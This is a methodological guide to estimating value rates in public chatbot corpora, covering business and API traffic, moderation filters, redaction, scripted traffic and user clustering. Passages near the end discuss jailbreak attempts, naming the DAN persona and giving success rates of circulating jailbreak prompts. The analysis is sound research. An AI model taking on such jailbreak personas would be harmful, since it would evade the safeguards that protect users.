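Conversation length is also ambiguous. The shared ChatGPT conversations average 5.3 turns, over three times the WildChat average. The ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected from donors average about 6 turns, which suggests that the difference isn't just due to people sharing their longest conversations. Shared links may therefore give a more realistic picture of length than either research interface, even though their topics are skewed.

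### Business accounts, APIs and agents

A random sample of consumer conversations would still miss much of what a model does. In a hypothetical example, a developer's consumer app handles 60 million conversations a month, 10% of which contain a warm reply, and its API handles 40 million, 1% of which do. Across all 100 million conversations, the rate is 6.4%. A perfect sample of the app's conversations would accurately give the app's rate of 10%, which is much higher than the model's overall rate.

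Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, a version that companies buy and administer centrally. Their data cover organisations that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2026 and exclude personal accounts, the API and other subscription plans. If an employee asks about a contract in the company workspace and about a divorce on a personal account, a sample from either source shows only part of that person's use.

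Companies that adopt the product aren't typical either. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter, and adopters spent far more on research and development. These figures don't cover small private firms. Within the average adopting firm, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users six months after adoption, and executives, founders and partners made up 9%. Early-career staff were about 7% of weekly users, but each sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm. Many users had no usable job title, so these shares are incomplete.

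The enterprise requests are recognisably office work. In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half with technical digital work. OpenAI reports that about 70% of use on consumer plans is unrelated to work. Values such as thoroughness may well be more common in the enterprise traffic, and warmth less common, but the study classified tasks and roles, not the values in the replies.

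*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) describes M365 Copilot, a workplace product, as an everyday assistant for knowledge work across many occupations. Its users shouldn't be confused with the Bing Copilot users in Hicke and Tomlinson's study, despite the similar product names.

API traffic is even less like ordinary conversation. Anthropic's September 2025 report found that both Claude.ai and the API were used heavily for coding, but that coding and office tasks made up a larger share of API traffic. The company's March 2026 report found that coding was moving from Claude.ai to automated work through the API. A fall in coding on Claude.ai may therefore mean only that programmers have switched to the API.

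Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, change how people interact with a model as well as what they ask for. Anthropic's June 2026 report compares chat and Cowork, an agent product for general work, with the coding agent Claude Code. When people wanted a blog post or article, the median exchange in chat and Cowork had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude also had more autonomy in Claude Code, by 0.37 points on a five-point scale. About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more within the same kinds of task, and the rest because they asked for different things. Matching the mix of tasks across the products would therefore leave most of the difference in autonomy.

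The mix of models differs too. Opus, Anthropic's most capable line of models at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, so an average over chat and Cowork mainly describes Anthropic's other models. The choice of model doesn't explain the whole gap in autonomy, since Claude Code sessions that used Sonnet still scored 0.26 points higher than Sonnet conversations in chat and Cowork.

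Even people in one profession use the two kinds of product differently. In a study of how researchers use Claude, data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions overall and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

The choice of product also affects the balance of men and women in a sample. In the survey that accompanies the June report, women made up 12% of about 9,700 respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage. The figure can't be taken as women's share of all Claude users, because people chose whether to answer and Anthropic dropped those with fewer than five sessions. Among the respondents, the share of sessions that were in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, after adjusting for occupation. If the same holds for other users, women make up a larger share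 of a sample of chat alone than of a sample of all Claude sessions.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers models from many developers. It analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and other users access to hundreds of models through one API. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. Among models with openly available weights, roleplay made up about 52% of tokens. *State of AI* suggests that these models attract roleplay because they often have looser content filters. A value rate for open-weight models on OpenRouter would therefore depend heavily on how they behave in fiction, much more than a rate for proprietary models would.

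The paper overstates its case in calling this traffic a representative cross-section of how people use language models. Many users of small models run them on their own machines, as the paper points out, and most users of ChatGPT or Claude have no reason to go through OpenRouter. The researchers had no access to the text of prompts or replies. Their topic labels come from a classifier that OpenRouter ran on about 0.25% of prompts and replies, only for customers who agreed to it in return for a discount. A company handling confidential documents may well decline, so its requests would be missing from the labels even though its tokens appear in the totals.

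Counting tokens also overstates programming's share of requests. In the paper, programming prompts are three to four times as long as general-purpose ones. If total tokens per request differ by the same factor, programming would make up only 20% to 25% of requests when it makes up half of all tokens.

### Questions to ask of a source

In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (2026), Guo reports researchers' complaint that AI companies release only the data they want others to see. One response is the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing datasets of conversations whose users agreed to share them. This makes independent checks possible, but people who would never agree to share a conversation are missing from all seven. Before using any source, public or private, an analyst should be able to answer these questions:

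1. Why did people use this service when they could have used another? A free model, a vote between two rivals and an employer's licence each bring in different requests.
2. Did the person who had the need also type the request? On an API, a developer may have written most of the prompt long before the end user arrived.
3. Who used the service but isn't in the data? The answer may lie in an age limit, a privacy setting, a minimum level of activity or a separate business plan.
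4. Where do the same people take their other requests? In Anthropic's survey, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions, so someone's occupation is a poor guide to what they ask.
5. Do the published shares count users, conversations, messages or tokens, and do they give each company or each person equal weight? Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues report the make-up of users both ways, once for all users together and once as an average across firms.
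6. Does another source use similar categories for a different group of users? If so, comparing the two, as with ShareChat and OpenAI's consumer sample, can show which requests are over-represented before anyone labels a single value.

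## Tracing what was removed before release

An analyst may know who used a chatbot but not how much of what they typed was published. Publishers remove conversations that a classifier flags, mask names that a program recognises, and delete the data of users who ask them to. Analysts then add their own filters. Any of these steps can shift a value rate, but an analyst who knows how many conversations a filter removed can calculate a limit on the shift.

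Suppose a filter removes a share g of the conversations. The rate before filtering was

v(before) = v(kept) + g × (v(removed) − v(kept)),

where v(kept) is the value rate in the remaining conversations and v(removed) is the rate in those the filter took out. The analyst can measure v(kept) but usually not v(removed), which could be anything from 0 to 100%. If v(kept) is 2% and the filter removed 1% of conversations, the earlier rate was between 1.98% and 2.98%. If it removed a third of them, the earlier rate could have been anywhere from 1.3% to 34.7%.

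### Counting conversations at each step

WildChat's raw log is a list of requests to OpenAI's models. Each request contains the whole conversation so far, so a chat with five exchanges appears as five overlapping records. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) report collecting 2,713,695 turns, each a user's message and the reply. They linked these into 1,054,528 conversations by matching the earlier text, the IP address and the browser details. Because some users' IP addresses changed mid-conversation, they relaxed the address requirement where necessary. A missed link would split one conversation into two, changing any per-conversation rate.

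They then held back 14,743 conversations for WildBench, a benchmark of challenging user requests, and released the other 1,039,785, with 2,639,415 turns. The held-back conversations were only 1.4% of the total, so holding them back can't have changed any value rate by more than 1.4 percentage points. But if the linking lost no turns, they averaged about five turns each, twice the average in the release. The same paper also gives the corpus size as 1,009,245 conversations, without explaining the difference. Only the larger figure fits the other counts.

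The extension, WildChat-4.8M, comes in two versions. Researchers have to request access to the full version. Kireyev (2026) notes in *RAW* that it keeps the flagged content that the public version leaves out. The full corpus that Karnam and colleagues counted has 1.54 million more conversations than the public release that Yan and colleagues list. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the two versions differ by the same number of toxic conversations.

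| Stage | Conversations | Removed to reach this stage |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, after linking turns | 1,054,528 | – |
| WildChat, after the benchmark hold-out | 1,039,785 | 14,743 (1.4%) |
| WildChat-4.8M, full version | 4,743,336 | not known |
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | 3,199,860 | 1,543,476 (32.5%) |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, all collected traffic | not published | – |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, released | 1,000,000 | not published |

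The name "WildChat-4.8M" is misleading for the public version. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes that version as containing around 4.8 million conversations, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports that about 1.4 million of its conversations are in English.

Zheng and colleagues drew the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M from a larger set. They don't report the size of that set or how many conversations they removed for containing personal information, so the formula sets no useful limit on the effect. They also seem to have kept some conversations that contained names and masked the names instead. The released file flags redacted conversations, according to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), and Kireyev quotes messages from the file with "NAME_1" in place of a name.

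Unlike the public version of WildChat-4.8M, LMSYS-Chat-1M keeps its unsafe conversations. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged at least one message in 54,427 of the dataset's conversations, or 5.4%. An analyst can therefore compute a value rate with and without the flagged conversations to see how a moderation filter would change it. Making the same comparison with WildChat-4.8M requires access to the full version.

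### What a moderation filter does to a value rate

In a hypothetical corpus, a classifier flags 6% of conversations. Harm prevention, mostly refusals and warnings to the user, appears in 40% of the flagged conversations and 2% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.06 × 40% + 0.94 × 2% = 4.3%. Once the publisher removes the flagged conversations, the measured rate falls to 2%, less than half the original.

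Filtering out flagged conversations makes a value that rarely comes up in them slightly more common in the remaining data. If the model expresses thoroughness in 15% of unflagged conversations and never in flagged ones, filtering raises the rate from 14.1% to 15%. An analyst could reasonably ignore the loss of 6% of conversations when studying thoroughness, but not when studying harm prevention.

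Models also differ greatly in how often they express harm prevention in flagged conversations. Kireyev sorted conversations into ten groups by OpenAI's moderation score and measured how often each model refused the opening request. In the highest-scoring group, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11% of the time, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo 42%, and the January 2024 version 26%. If a publisher removes these conversations, the models will look more alike than they are.

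The same problem appears in LMSYS-Chat-1M. When a user message was flagged, the classifier also flagged a reply in about 85% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, an open model, but in only 6% of those with Llama-2-13B-chat, which had more safety training. Removing flagged conversations would take out many in which Vicuna complied and many in which Llama probably refused. The remaining data would make Vicuna look safer than it is and hide much of Llama's caution.

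A filter that checks replies can even make refusals overrepresented in the released data. Suppose 100 users ask for a romantic scene in words that the classifier doesn't flag. The model writes something explicit for 60 of them and declines the other 40. If the classifier flags all 60 explicit replies and the publisher removes those conversations, only refusals remain, and the model appears to decline every such request. The direction of the bias depends partly on whether the user's message or the model's reply triggered the flag. An analyst can't determine that direction if the publisher reports only the number of toxic conversations removed.

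Zheng and colleagues also count a conversation as unsafe if the classifier flags any message in it, so long conversations qualify more easily, just as they do for value labels. If every exchange independently had a 10% chance of a flag, 10% of conversations with one exchange would count as unsafe, compared with 41% of those with five. In practice, flags cluster, since someone writing an erotic story will probably trigger several, so the true difference is smaller. But values that emerge late in a conversation will still tend to be lost more often.

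This may help explain why the public version of WildChat-4.8M is missing nearly a third of the corpus, when Zhao and colleagues' classifiers had flagged only about a tenth of user turns in the original release. WildChat-4.8M also covers another 15 months, and users may have made more sexual or violent requests in that period. Either way, the share of turns flagged in the original paper is not a reliable estimate of how much the public version lacks.

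### Different classifiers remove different conversations

Zhao and colleagues checked the original WildChat for toxicity with two classifiers, OpenAI's and the open-source Detoxify. They counted any turn with a Detoxify score above 0.1 as toxic, a threshold they chose after initial experiments. The table gives the share of turns flagged.

| | Detoxify | OpenAI Moderation | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
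| User messages | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Model replies | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

Only about a third of the user messages flagged by either of the two classifiers were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier misses many toxic messages that the other catches. Using both catches more, but also removes more of the conversations in which a model might express harm prevention.

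To sketch the effect, suppose that 6% of conversations in the illustrative corpus above are flagged by at least one classifier, and that the two classifiers' flags overlap in the same proportions as they do for WildChat's user messages. Suppose also that harm prevention appears in 40% of flagged conversations, whichever classifier flagged them.

| What the publisher removes | Share of corpus removed | Harm prevention in the rest |
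|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 4.3% |
| Conversations flagged by both | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Conversations flagged by OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Conversations flagged by Detoxify | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Conversations flagged by either | 6.0% | 2.0% |

All five rates come from the same model talking to the same people. A researcher comparing a corpus filtered with one classifier to a corpus filtered with the other could easily mistake the effect of the classifiers for a difference between models.

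The choice of classifier can also change which product would lose a larger share of its replies to filtering. In ShareChat, Yan and colleagues found that Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies and 3.7% of Grok's, whereas OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.1% of Claude's and 6.3% of Grok's. The Claude sample is small, and they warn that its rates are uncertain.

Reproducing a filter requires the classifier's threshold and version as well as its name. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* also used Detoxify to remove toxic WildChat conversations, but with a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.1, which lets much more through. Zheng and colleagues built a deliberately hard test largely from toxic messages that one version of OpenAI's classifier had missed. The next version scored 0.36 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 (micro-F1), compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. Unflagged messages therefore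 can't be assumed harmless, though this test doesn't measure how much the classifier misses in ordinary traffic.

The model that labels the values can act as another filter. When Kireyev asked an OpenAI model to mark refusals, OpenAI's content filter rejected some of the conversations, so an open model labelled those instead. With this fallback, about 99% of conversations got a label. Without it, the unlabelled conversations would have been mainly risky ones, where refusals are most common. An analyst should count unlabelled conversations and check what they contain before excluding them from the denominator.

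### How redaction affects the labels

Redaction keeps a conversation in the corpus but removes details from it. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues masked names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses. They searched for these using Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal information, along with name-recognition software and some rules of their own.

A labeller often needs the details that redaction removes. In an invented example, a user asks for a cruel poem about NAME_1, and the model suggests a gentler one. If NAME_1 is a classmate, the reply may help protect someone from bullying. If NAME_1 is a politician, the reply might express political neutrality, and if NAME_1 is a cartoon villain, it may only reflect squeamishness. The labeller sees the same text in all three cases and has to guess which value applies or choose a vague label such as "kindness".

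Masking a name can hide what a message is about. One LMSYS-Chat-1M message that Kireyev quotes asks the model to pretend to be NAME_1, "which stands for 'do anything now'". The missing name is evidently DAN, a well-known persona for jailbreak attempts, which are messages written to get a model to produce what it is trained to refuse. Readers can infer the name from the surrounding words here, but they might not be able to in a shorter message. In another message, the masked name belongs to a fictional character from the Transformers franchise, so masking it protected no one's privacy.

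Masking can also remove evidence from the model's replies. If a reply gives a crisis line's number or links to a source, and the tool masks the number or link, the labeller has less reason to record care or transparency. The effect probably varies by language, because Zhao and colleagues' redaction covers ten languages, but their corpus contains at least 68.

Redaction does not catch everything. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts that researchers found personal information still in WildChat and told its creators, who then removed more of it. Copies of the corpus downloaded at different times may therefore have different text for the same conversation.

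An analyst can test how much redaction affects the labels by taking conversations with no masked details, running the same redaction tool on them with stricter settings, and labelling both versions. If the share labelled as care falls from, say, 12% to 10%, the labels depend on the kind of detail that redaction removes. Comparing redacted conversations with unredacted ones would be less informative, because people who mention names and phone numbers probably ask about different things than people who don't.

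### Deletions and minimum group sizes

Some users withdraw after a dataset is published. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) notes that the latest version of WildChat leaves out users who asked for removal. The paper's own data release contains only conversation IDs and labels. Readers have to fetch the text from the official corpus, so later removals from WildChat also apply to the paper's data. This respects the users' wishes, but someone repeating the study later may not get exactly the same sample.

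Like opt-outs, deletions probably remove conversations about private subjects more often than others. But if they amount to 0.1% of a corpus, they can't change any rate measured over the whole corpus by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Opt-outs from a developer's data could have a much larger effect, because a privacy setting is easier to find than the maintainer of a research dataset, and developers rarely publish how many people opt out.

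Corpora of shared links also change over time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a ShareChat file, downloaded in August 2026, that has 129,584 conversations, while Yan and colleagues' paper reports 142,808. The file is a language-filtered release, and it is missing 15.6% of Perplexity conversations but only 8.4% of ChatGPT's and 3.7% of Claude's. This uneven loss would slightly shift the average value rate across all the products even if each product's own rate stayed the same.

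A successor called *sharetrawl* keeps toxic output and adds new links every week. In September 2026 it had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms. Users must delete any conversation that the maintainers report as removed. Because the contents change, identifying the data requires the download date as well as the dataset's name.

Developers protect privacy with two kinds of minimum group size, which have different effects. Hicke and Tomlinson report every Bing Copilot figure as an average over more than 200 users. This rule hides small groups of people, but it still allows reporting a value that appears in one conversation in a thousand, as long as the average covers enough users. Anthropic's minimum applies to the category, so it can hide the rare value.

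A rule that hides values found in too few conversations hides more of them when the sample is smaller. If the minimum is 50 conversations, for example, the rule hides only values that appear in less than about 0.02% of a sample of 300,000. If the developer splits that sample by language and model and applies the rule to each group of 5,000, the rule hides every value that appears in less than 1% of a group. A value could then appear in the overall results but be missing from every group.

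Researchers should therefore not enter a missing value as zero, because the true rate lies between zero and the minimum count divided by the sample size. These hidden rates can add up when a labeller uses many names for similar things. If "courage", "bravery" and 18 other variants each appear in 0.5% of a group of 5,000, the rule hides all 20, although together they could cover up to 10% of the conversations. Merging similar names before applying the minimum avoids most of this loss, but only the developer can do it.

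### Analysts' own filters

Researchers who download a corpus rarely use all of it. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied how often ChatGPT fails users without the users showing any sign of a problem. They began with WildChat's 1,039,785 conversations and kept the 478,498 in English. They then dropped conversations in which the model immediately refused and nothing of substance followed, along with those tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify. They drew 100,000 at random from the remainder.

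They found failures in 63% of these, and judged 79% of the failures invisible. The exclusions make sense for that purpose, since an abrupt refusal with no further exchange offers little to analyse. But they don't report how many conversations they excluded, so readers can't tell how much the figures might differ for all English conversations. Their sample would also be poor for measuring harm prevention, because they removed jailbreak attempts and requests for explicit content, where models often express it.

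Dropping refusals has a further drawback, because it selects conversations by how the model responded. Kireyev found ten conversations in which the same version of GPT-4 Turbo received the same prompt, asking for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once. Removing refusals would leave only the conversation in which it complied, so a model that usually refuses this request would seem to always accept it. Filtering by prompt would remove all ten, which loses information about such requests but doesn't misrepresent how the model handles other requests.

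Many studies apply several filters in a row. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* kept 247,830 conversations from the public version of WildChat-4.8M, under 8% of that version and about 5% of the full corpus. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) also started with the public version, then removed non-English conversations, repeated templates, conversations with only one user message, and any conversation containing certain toxic strings. To exclude one prolific user's conversations, it dropped every conversation that mentions any of four characters from a video game, which would also remove other people's conversations about that game.

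These filters suit the training of simulated users, but a value rate calculated from the filtered data would describe only a narrow kind of conversation. For example, requiring several user messages removes conversations in which the user got a satisfactory answer straight away or gave up after the first reply.

The publisher's exclusions also affect analyses that add none of their own. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from the public version of WildChat-4.8M and found that most were related to work. It concluded that the Australian conversations were more work-oriented than those in OpenAI's worldwide figures. But the public version leaves out flagged conversations, most of which are probably not about work. As a hypothetical example, if 55% of the public Australian conversations were about work, and filtering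 had removed a third of all Australian conversations, none of them about work, the share before filtering would have been 37%.

Analysts' most useful safeguard is to calculate the value rate before and after each filter they control, and to publish both rates with the number of conversations removed. If the rate of harm prevention falls from 4.3% to 4.2% when they remove non-English conversations, and then to 2% when they remove flagged ones, readers can see that the second filter caused most of the drop. For filters that the publisher applied, analysts can give the dataset's exact name, version and download date, and use the formula at the start of this section to calculate how far the missing conversations could have moved the rate.

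## Finding heavy users, scripted traffic and jailbreak attempts

A few people or programs can supply much of a corpus even after publishers and analysts have filtered it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* found that fiction made up 34% of the English conversations in the original WildChat, but only 7.1% when the researchers kept one conversation per user. Of the users who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. With the illustrative rates for imagination used earlier, 60% in fiction and 5% elsewhere, a model's overall rate for imagination would be 23.7% across all the conversations and 8.9% with one conversation per user.

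An analyst can look for heavy users, scripted traffic and jailbreak attempts by counting conversations per address, checking for spikes by day, grouping near-identical openings, and tracing where the flagged content comes from. Each step catches some ordinary users by mistake and misses some of what it is meant to find.

### Counting conversations per address

In WildChat, researchers have to count conversations by hashed IP address. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded every address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and every address with more than 161 conversations, the highest count shared by at least ten addresses. These rules removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than one in 500, but those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the public version of WildChat-4.8M.

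Hicke and Tomlinson wanted to remove shared networks, such as a university's or an office's, where many people use one address. But the limit of 161 also removes individuals. WildChat-4.8M covers 29 months, so anyone who used the service slightly more than once a week throughout would exceed it. The 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Karnam and colleagues averaged 460 conversations each, although they were selected for being active.

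Changing addresses cause the opposite error, because one person looks like several light users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* tried to correct this by treating two addresses as one user if they were in the same state and had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. The paper acknowledges that this method can also merge strangers who pasted the same popular prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that the browser details sent with each request rarely change, so matching details are further evidence that two addresses belong to one person, although many people have identical browsers.

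### Looking for spikes by day

A program that spreads its requests over many addresses will stay under any per-address limit, but it may still show up in the daily totals. The spikes that Hicke and Tomlinson found in WildChat-4.8M after September 2024 appear in both the number of conversations and the number of addresses. The share of conversations from returning addresses fell at the same time. Scripts most likely used a stream of new addresses, each of which looked like a new user with one or two conversations.

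Many of the requests in the spikes repeat long templates, such as those for translating recipes into French or extracting names and concepts from a financial text. Removing every conversation that used a common template shrank the spikes by more than half but left an implausible number of users. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore analysed only conversations from before September 2024.

Their cutoff is simple and easy to reproduce, but it removes ordinary conversations from the last eleven months, including every conversation with some models. Kireyev dates WildChat's conversations with GPT-4.1 mini to between April and July 2025, so an analyst who applies the cutoff can't estimate a value rate for that model.

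Some traffic spikes come from people rather than scripts. WildChat's users have shared links to the service on Reddit, and a popular post could bring thousands of visitors in a day. A script that sends twenty requests a day, however, produces no spike. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no dates, so researchers can't look for spikes in it.

### Grouping near-identical openings

Scripts usually send the same text repeatedly, so the opening message is often better evidence than the address or the date. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which together made up 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The ten most common alone accounted for more than 15%. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) used a looser method, counting seven-word sequences in WildChat's opening messages and inspecting the most frequent ones by hand. One template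 appeared in 81,196 conversations, and removing all near-duplicates left only 384,336 conversations.

Most of these templates are for routine processing, which gives a model little occasion to express values. But the most common one sets up a chatbot for a gaming group, with instructions to be conversational and playful. It appears in 200,698 conversations, or 6.3% of the corpus. If a labeller marked playfulness in all of them, the template would raise the model's rate of playfulness by up to 6.3 percentage points.

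Matching the first 500 characters misses a script that puts the changing part of its request at the start. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) instead searched for 120-character passages repeated anywhere in a user's messages. It classed a user as scripted if the same passage occurred in eight or more messages, or in five or more if it also passed a 40% coverage test. This removed 5,777 accounts from the English part of the original WildChat and left 92,557.

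Such a rule will also flag some people. *AI Fiction in the Wild* describes a user who revised one time-travel story in more than 30 similar conversations, changing a few details each time. The eight-message rule would classify this person as a script. Deleting the account would remove a genuine user for a habit that is common among WildChat's fiction writers.

A map of the corpus can reveal repetition that nobody thought to search for. *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) places conversations with similar opening messages close together. It shows an isolated cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and another of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In WildChat, the user can click on a hashed address to list all its conversations and check whether a cluster has one source or hundreds. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no addresses, so the origin of the chemistry questions remains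 unclear. Zheng and colleagues found many messages built on the same template in two of the 20 topic clusters they examined in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They suspected that scripts had submitted the messages in batches, but left the duplicates in the dataset.

Deng and colleagues intend the map for exploration, not for final counts. It displays only 1,500 conversations from each corpus at a time, so a template that makes up 0.5% of a corpus would appear as seven or eight dots.

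Popular prompts are the main source of false alarms in this step. Many visitors to Chatbot Arena try the same riddles on new models, and their messages can look like the output of a script. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-exchange conversations from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in the month with the most duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The study used raw requests because Arena had removed duplicates from the data it released. A value rate calculated from the released data therefore gives a popular riddle less weight than it had in actual traffic.

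An analyst can distinguish a popular prompt from a script by counting how many addresses sent it, over how many days, and how often the senders replied to the answer. A prompt that arrives from 500 addresses over a year, with varied follow-up messages, probably comes from people. The image-prompt template in WildChat is harder to classify. It appears in 145,547 conversations, but it is the only one of the ten most common templates that doesn't belong to the late spikes. It could come from a program running steadily or from many people pasting instructions they found online.

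### Checking where flagged content comes from

Flagged messages are common in both public corpora, but the published rates are hard to compare. In the original WildChat, 17% of English conversations contain a message flagged by OpenAI's moderation classifier or by Detoxify. The 5.4% reported for LMSYS-Chat-1M uses OpenAI's classifier alone. With that classifier, WildChat's rate for user messages is about twice that of LMSYS-Chat-1M, but Zhao and colleagues estimated the LMSYS-Chat-1M rate in this comparison from a random sample of only 1,000 examples, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

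A moderation flag is poor evidence of a jailbreak attempt. Of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged in WildChat, 88.5% were sexual, and many of these may be plain requests for erotic stories. Fiction accounts for 71% of the flagged English conversations. Deleting flagged conversations to exclude jailbreak attempts would remove 35% of the fiction but only 7% of everything else.

Zhao and colleagues also counted jailbreak attempts more directly, by searching for the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts that circulate online. They found 9,845 uses in WildChat, in at most about 1% of conversations. The count is a minimum for jailbreak attempts because it leaves out less popular prompts and those that users wrote themselves. The uses came from at most 1,297 addresses, or 0.6% of the total, an average of about eight or more per address.

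The choice of unit also affects the average success rate. The classifiers flagged the model's reply in 16% to 71% of uses, depending on the prompt. Weighting each prompt by its number of uses gives an average of 52%, while weighting it by its number of addresses gives 44%. The second average is lower mainly because the least successful prompt had the most users, and they repeated it less often than users of some other prompts did.

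Zheng and colleagues call any conversation with a flagged user message a jailbreak attempt. This definition is too broad for the reasons above, but their counts show that flagged messages are spread unevenly across the models in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% |
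| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 3.5% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% |

Vicuna-33B accounts for 3% of the corpus but at least 13% of its flagged conversations. Perhaps many users discovered that it would write what they wanted, or a few people used it constantly, but nobody can tell which without user identifiers. Either way, directly comparing harm prevention in Vicuna-33B and GPT-3.5-Turbo would mean comparing how they handled very different requests.

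### How users respond to refusals in different traffic

Unusual traffic also brings in unusual users, whose reactions affect the rest of a conversation. For example, Kireyev's study measured how much less likely people are to write again after a model refuses their request.

Kireyev used the randomness in language models' replies as a natural experiment to study how refusals affect whether users continue a conversation. The same model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. Comparing all refused conversations with answered ones would be misleading, because models tend to refuse risky requests, and the people who send those are less likely to continue whatever the reply.

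Kireyev kept only opening messages with a moderation score above 0.01. A language model labelled whether each first reply was a refusal, and the outcome was whether the user sent another message. Statistical models used the moderation score and the opening message's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to predict how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue. The final estimate combines the two predictions to compare refused conversations with similar ones that got an answer. It is valid only if no factor missing from the score and the embedding influenced both the refusal and whether the user continued.

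The study covers 15 models and 354,127 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the full version of WildChat-4.8M. In seven of the 13 estimates precise enough for the main analysis, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again.

The same snapshot of GPT-4o appears in two samples of WildChat traffic from roughly the same months. In the sample of general traffic, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 7.6 percentage points. In the sample chosen for its risky content, the reduction was 2.9 points. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on the users as well as the model.

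That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between the two estimates suggests. Their 95% intervals, 2.7 to 12.6 points and 1.5 to 4.4 points, overlap. If the two samples were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −0.5 to 9.9 points, so the gap could be due to chance. For GPT-4o mini, the pattern is reversed: the reduction is smaller in general traffic (1.0 points) than in risky traffic (4.9), although neither is clearly different from zero. Kireyev also applied the 0.01 threshold to the general sample before estimating the reduction, so both figures describe fairly risky messages.

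The study is still a good reason not to apply results from one slice of traffic to another, and Kireyev warns against applying its figures to consumer products. If users in one population leave after a refusal more often than users in another, values that usually appear later in a conversation will be rarer in that population's conversations.

### Why repeated users make an estimate less certain

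Kireyev's results show how much multiple conversations from the same address can widen the margin of error, which matters for anyone counting values. For GPT-3.5-turbo in risky traffic, a refusal seemed to make users 8.2 points more likely to continue. The 95% interval was 6.0 to 10.3 points when every conversation was treated as independent. When Kireyev allowed for several conversations coming from the same address, the standard error grew by a factor of 6.55 and the interval widened to between −5.9 and 22.2 points, which includes zero.

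The apparent effect came largely from persistent users. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. Separately, Kireyev paired refused prompts with similar answered ones, and the estimate fell from 7.0 points to 1.9 when only pairs from different addresses were allowed.

The wider interval comes from a cluster-robust standard error, which treats the user as the independent unit. For a value rate ȳ from n conversations, it is approximately

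(1/n) × √( Σ over users of (Σ over the user's conversations of (y − ȳ))² ),

where y is 1 if a conversation has the label and 0 if it doesn't. Because the formula adds up each user's deviations before squaring them, a hundred similar conversations from one person count as one large deviation and not as a hundred small ones that mostly cancel out.

The GPT-3.5-turbo sample had 29,936 conversations from 10,130 addresses, about three each. If every address had contributed exactly that many, the standard error could have grown by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7. It grew by a factor of 6.55, which means that a few addresses dominate the estimate. Standard error shrinks with the square root of sample size, so the estimate was only as precise as one from about 29,936/6.55², or 700, independent conversations.

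The share of conversations from repeat users doesn't reliably predict how much clustering will widen the interval. In the GPT-4.1 mini sample, 96% of conversations came from addresses with more than one conversation, but clustering widened the interval only from 0.8 points to 1.0. Analysts therefore have to calculate the clustered error for each value and each model.

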